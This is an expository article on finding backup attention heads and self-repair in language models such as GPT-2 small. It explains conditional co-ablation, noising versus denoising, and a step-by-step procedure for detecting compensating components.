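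The known backups in GPT-2 small are not completely silent, so these methods may still pick up a weak signal from them. Gong and colleagues proved that a completely silent backup can look identical to an irrelevant component. The backup in the example scores 0.6 only if measured while the main head is missing.

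## Corrections that remove several components together

Researchers can find a backup that does nothing in the intact model, but they have to remove the main component first. A network with one main part and one backup shows why:

output = p + (1 − p) × a

The main part supplies p, which is normally 1 and is 0 when that part is ablated. The backup's activation, a, is also normally 1 and is 0 when the backup is ablated. The network multiplies a by 1 − p, so the backup adds nothing while the main part works and supplies the whole output when only the main part is ablated.

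| Ablated | Main part adds | Backup adds | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Main part | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Backup | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing either part alone changes nothing, and removing both loses everything, so single ablations miss both parts.

Testing every combination of components would reveal the backup, but the number of combinations grows too fast. GPT-2 small has only 144 heads, and they form 10,296 pairs and more than 17 million sets of four, the size needed to remove the three name movers and one possible backup together.

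### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues avoid this search by assuming that the researcher already knows the main components. Their method, conditional co-ablation, removes the whole main set and looks for other components that have become more important. The score of a component u is

score = size of u's effect with the main set removed − size of u's effect with the main set present

Here u's effect is the change in all the logits when the researcher ablates u. To measure this effect with the main set removed, the method compares a run without the main set to a run without the main set or u, so the damage from removing the main set cancels out. The method then subtracts u's effect with the main set intact, so a component that matters equally in both situations scores 0.

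To measure the size of an effect, let v be the change in a token's logit and q the probability that the intact model gives that token. Then

average change = sum of q × v over all tokens

size = sum of q × (v − average change)² over all tokens

The size of a change is the variance of the logit changes, weighted by probability and averaged over the prompts. An equal shift in every logit has size 0 because it leaves the probabilities unchanged. Tokens with very low probability contribute little. For small changes, the size is about twice the KL divergence between the old and new predictions. Researchers can calculate it without knowing the right answer.

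Suppose the output of the small network is the logit of "Mary", and the only other token is "John", with a logit of 0. In the intact model, "Mary" has a logit of 1 and a probability of 0.73. Ablating the backup changes nothing while the main part is present, so the size is 0. With the main part removed, ablating the backup changes Mary's logit by 1 and leaves John's alone, and the size is

0.73 × (1 − 0.73)² + 0.27 × (0 − 0.73)² ≈ 0.20

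The backup therefore scores 0.20 − 0 = 0.20, while a component with no influence on the output scores 0.

For N candidates, the method takes 2N + 2 forward passes per prompt. Each candidate needs one pass with the main set and one without it, and all candidates share the two passes that ablate no candidate. GPT-2 small has 141 heads that are not name movers, so it needs 284 passes per prompt. With 48 prompts on a single GPU, scoring took about 6 seconds for GPT-2 small and 6 minutes for the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B.

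### The two propositions

The first of two mathematical results is that a silent backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in the intact model. The proof adds an irrelevant component, also with an activation of 1, to a network like the one above. Ablating either component alone has no effect. Both also have a gradient of zero, in the backup's case because the network multiplies its activation by 1 − p, which is 0. Any score that depends only on activations, single-component ablation effects and gradients must therefore rank the two equally.

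The interaction between two components is the effect of removing both minus the sum of their separate effects. In the small network, it is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. With three name movers, a candidate head can interact with each one, with each pair and with all three at once, which gives seven terms. Gong and colleagues' second result proves that removing all three name movers changes the candidate's effect by exactly the sum of these terms.

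The sum matters because a backup might stay inactive until all the name movers are removed. Its interactions with single name movers and with pairs would then all be 0, and only the seventh term would be nonzero. Such cases seem to contribute little on the name task. A version of the score that counted only interactions with single name movers ranked the known backups almost as well as the full sum did, although it needed about twice as many passes.

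This second result is an identity that holds for any network, so it does not show that a given interaction is repair. Terms with opposite signs can also cancel, so a component that interacts strongly with individual name movers could still score close to 0.

### Finding the known backups

Gong and colleagues gave the method the three name movers in GPT-2 small and checked where it ranked the eight backups that Wang and colleagues had listed. They report ROC-AUC, which is how often a backup ranks above a head that isn't a backup. A random order would score 0.5. The paper's baseline and incompleteness figures differ between versions. All figures in this section come from the version of 23 September 2026.

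| How the score measures a head's effect | Name movers present | Name movers removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 0.603 | 0.758 | 0.941 |
| Attribution patching | 0.650 | 0.767 | 0.911 |
| GradDrop | 0.665 | 0.779 | 0.938 |

The top right figure is for conditional co-ablation. The gradient methods do almost as well once they use the same subtraction, so most of the improvement comes from comparing the two situations rather than from ablation itself. Measuring effects only after the removal works less well because heads that were important all along stay near the top of the ranking.

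Only eight of the 141 heads are backups, so the ranking still contains many errors despite its high ROC-AUC. Two of the eight are outside the top twenty. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ROC-AUC is 0.885 to 0.986. All eight backups are in the last three layers, so a score that favoured late heads would also get a high ROC-AUC. When Gong and colleagues ranked only the heads in those layers, co-ablation still reached 0.909, compared with 0.691 for single ablation.

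The result depends on removing the name movers specifically. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, the researchers chose the 16 that most resembled the name movers in depth, damage to the name margin and overall effect on the output. Removing these sets instead gave an average ROC-AUC of about 0.40 on new prompts, slightly worse than chance. General disruption therefore does not explain why the backups become more important.

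Including only one of the three name movers in the main set did no harm in this test, and the ROC-AUC was still 0.94. Adding unrelated heads to all three lowered it to 0.92 with one extra head and 0.74 with four.

Freezing the normalization factors raised the score from 0.941 to 0.983. Mean ablation, which replaces heads with their average output instead of zeros, raised it to 0.974, perhaps because it usually changes the normalization less.

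Two simpler measures that require no ablation also did well. A head's attention to the right name in the intact model gave 0.96, though this measure works only if the researcher already knows what a name mover does. How closely the size of a head's output tracks that of the name movers gave 0.93. These results show that the known backups are an easier case than the perfectly silent backups in the first proposition, so they do not contradict it.

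A task-specific measure scored 0.971, slightly better than co-ablation. It ranks heads by how much their direct effect on the name margin changes when the name movers are removed. Wang and colleagues used almost the same measure to compile the list of backups, so it has an advantage in this test. It also requires the researcher to know the right and wrong answers.

### Completing a circuit

Finding the listed heads is only useful if they help to explain the model. Gong and colleagues therefore tested whether adding the heads to a circuit makes it respond to damage as the full model does. They measured how much the name margin falls after the removal of the name movers, first in the full model and then in a model that keeps only the circuit's heads and replaces all the others with averages. The gap between the two falls is the circuit's incompleteness:

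| Heads added to the circuit without backups | Incompleteness |
|---|---|
| None | 0.474 |
| Eight random heads | 0.499 |
| Eight documented backups | 0.300 |
| Top eight by co-ablation | 0.236 |
| Top eight by effect after the removal alone | 0.181 |

Co-ablation halves the gap, but the score without the subtraction reduces it further. A circuit can match the size of the full model's response without containing the heads that produce that response, so a small gap does not prove that a method has found the backup heads.

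In a stricter comparison, the researchers removed the name movers plus eight selected heads and checked how closely the result matched removing the name movers plus the eight documented backups. On average, the name margins differed by 0.99 logits for heads selected by co-ablation, 1.71 for heads with the largest effects after the name movers were removed, and 1.24 for random heads. Co-ablation gave the closest match, but it was only 0.25 logits closer than random heads.

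### Other mechanisms and models

Backups have been documented for only one task in one model, so Gong and colleagues needed another standard for other cases. They removed a main set, froze one candidate head at its original output and recorded the further loss, which measures the repair that depends on the candidate's response. They did this for four types of head, with three types of prompt for each.

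The co-ablation score and the measured repair were positively correlated in 11 of the 12 cases, but the mean rank correlation was only 0.123. It was about 0.20 for name movers and 0.19 for induction heads, but 0.07 for S-inhibition heads and 0.03 for duplicate-token heads. The ranking is therefore a weak predictor of how much a particular head repairs. Part of the mismatch may arise because a head can become more important without changing its output, for instance if later heads stop cancelling it, in which case freezing it would have no effect.

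For eight other models, the researchers used induction heads. They removed each model's four strongest induction heads together with ten more heads that a method had selected, and measured how much worse the model became at continuing repeated sequences. The table gives this loss as a multiple of the loss with ten random heads:

| Model | Co-ablation | Single ablation | GradDrop | Next ten induction heads |
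|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1.88 | 2.04 | 1.89 | 1.91 |
| Pythia-410M | 6.57 | 6.56 | 4.41 | 4.87 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 4.98 | 3.94 | 3.76 | 3.74 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 4.60 | 8.76 | 7.68 | 6.94 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.99 | 2.74 | 2.12 | 2.50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.46 | 3.15 | 22.36 | 3.68 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2.80 | 2.55 | 3.52 | 4.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.89 | 3.82 | 2.11 | 1.84 |

Co-ablation beat random selection in every model, but without the large advantage it had on the name task. Single ablation and GradDrop each did better than co-ablation in three of the eight models. The test also does not isolate backups, because removing ten heads that were already copying in the intact model would cause a large loss too, even if none of them had responded to the removal of the first four.

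### Repair that the score misses

Because the score compares the sizes of effects, it doesn't distinguish heads that help the right answer from heads that harm it. It therefore misses one of the main forms of self-repair, in which a negative head repairs the margin by doing less harm. The head's effect shrinks, so its score falls.

Measurements by Vaidyanathan and colleagues show how much this can matter. They replaced each head's output in GPT-2 small with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names, and recorded how much the name margin fell. Then they did the same with the name movers already ablated. The last column applies the squared size from co-ablation to their figures, using the name margin alone:

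| Head | Effect with name movers present | Effect with name movers ablated | Change | Change in squared size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L10H2 (backup) | +0.05 | +0.31 | +0.26 | +0.09 |
| L11H2 (backup) | −0.36 | +0.24 | +0.60 | −0.07 |
| L10H7 (negative head) | −1.25 | +0.27 | +1.52 | −1.49 |

L10H7 changes most in favour of the right answer but would come last in a ranking by size. L11H2 goes from harming the right answer to helping it, and it too would get a negative score. The real co-ablation score covers the whole vocabulary, so its values will differ, but it has the same problem. The task-specific measure keeps the sign, and its top eight repeatedly included L10H7. Gong and colleagues treat this as a mistake because L10H7 is not on the list of backups, but it is an advantage for someone who wants to find everything that compensates.

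The same measurements cast doubt on the list. L9H0, L10H1 and L10H10 behave like name movers in the intact model, but their effects changed by at most 0.02 when Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the name movers. If the same is true with zero ablation, a method that looks for heads whose importance grows should not rank these three highly, and a perfect ROC-AUC would not be desirable. An increase in a head's importance also doesn't show that the ablation switched the head on, because Ahmad and colleagues interpret the increase as the release of a counterweight that was already there.

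### Either-or redundancy

Another way to find redundant components is to swap outputs between two prompts in both directions. In noising, a researcher runs the model on the original prompt and replaces one component's output with its value on an altered prompt. In denoising, the researcher runs the model on the altered prompt and restores one component's original output.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains why the choice matters. If a later component works as long as either of two heads does, noising one head has no effect because the other is still working. Denoising either head restores the result. If the later component needs both heads, the reverse is true. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call these OR and AND gates, and add a third type, the ADDER, in which each head contributes separately. With two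 heads that each supply 1, the outputs are:

| Type | Both heads work | One works | Neither works | Loss from noising one | Gain from denoising one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Chen and colleagues therefore search for a circuit using both noising and denoising. They classify a connection as OR if only denoising finds it, AND if only noising finds it, and ADDER if both do. The two searches must keep about the same number of connections, or many ADDER connections end up in the wrong group.

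They tested this in GPT-2 small on the name task and two others. Removing the circuits found by the combined search damaged the model more than removing circuits of the same size found by noising alone, although the two kinds of circuit performed about equally well on their own. This suggests that the combined search left fewer substitutes behind. Almost all the OR connections into a given component came from heads with the same role. For example, several S-inhibition heads fed one backup name mover, and any one of them was apparently enough. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) also reports that heads with the same role, such as name movers, are mostly redundant with each other.

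In GPT-2 small, denoising detects heads that noising misses. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the four backup heads most like name movers ranked between 4th and 12th of all heads by denoising, but between 15th and 128th by noising. L9H9, a main name mover, had an effect of 2.58 logits by denoising and 0.29 by noising. Denoising is worse than noising at detecting induction and duplicate-token heads, because restoring one of them has little effect when the rest of the model is processing a sentence without a repeated name.

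The network with p and a is also an OR gate, since its output is 1 if either part works. Swapping p and a leaves the formula unchanged, so ablations alone cannot show which part is the main one, though the direct effect of each part in the intact model can.

Denoising finds the backup in that network because the backup's activation is 1 even while it has no influence. Denoising would fail if the main part silenced the backup, because the output restored from the intact run would be 0. Name movers act on the backup heads in roughly this way, by reducing their attention to "Mary", although they do not silence them completely. Co-ablation can find a fully silenced backup because it lets the backup respond to the loss of the main part before testing it.

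### A practical procedure

A researcher who suspects self-repair could combine these methods as follows:

1. Calculate the direct effect of every component in an ordinary run, and choose a main set from those with the largest effects. Leave out doubtful cases, because unrelated heads did more harm in the name-task test than missing ones.
2. Ablate the main set as a group, using average outputs or frozen normalization. If the loss is much smaller than the combined direct effects, something has probably compensated.
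3. Ablate every other component in turn, once with the main set present and once without it, and subtract the first effect from the second. If the right answer is known, use the signed change in its margin, which also picks up negative heads. Otherwise use the probability-weighted size.
4. Repeat the third step with a few other sets that cause similar damage. Discard components that gain importance whichever set is missing.
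5. Remove the main set again and freeze the remaining candidates at their original outputs. A further loss, compared with freezing random components from the same layers, shows that their response was supporting the answer.
6. On new prompts, ablate the main set and the candidates together, and report this loss next to the losses from ablating each group alone. Check unrelated text too, since a large joint loss can also mean that the model has stopped working in general.
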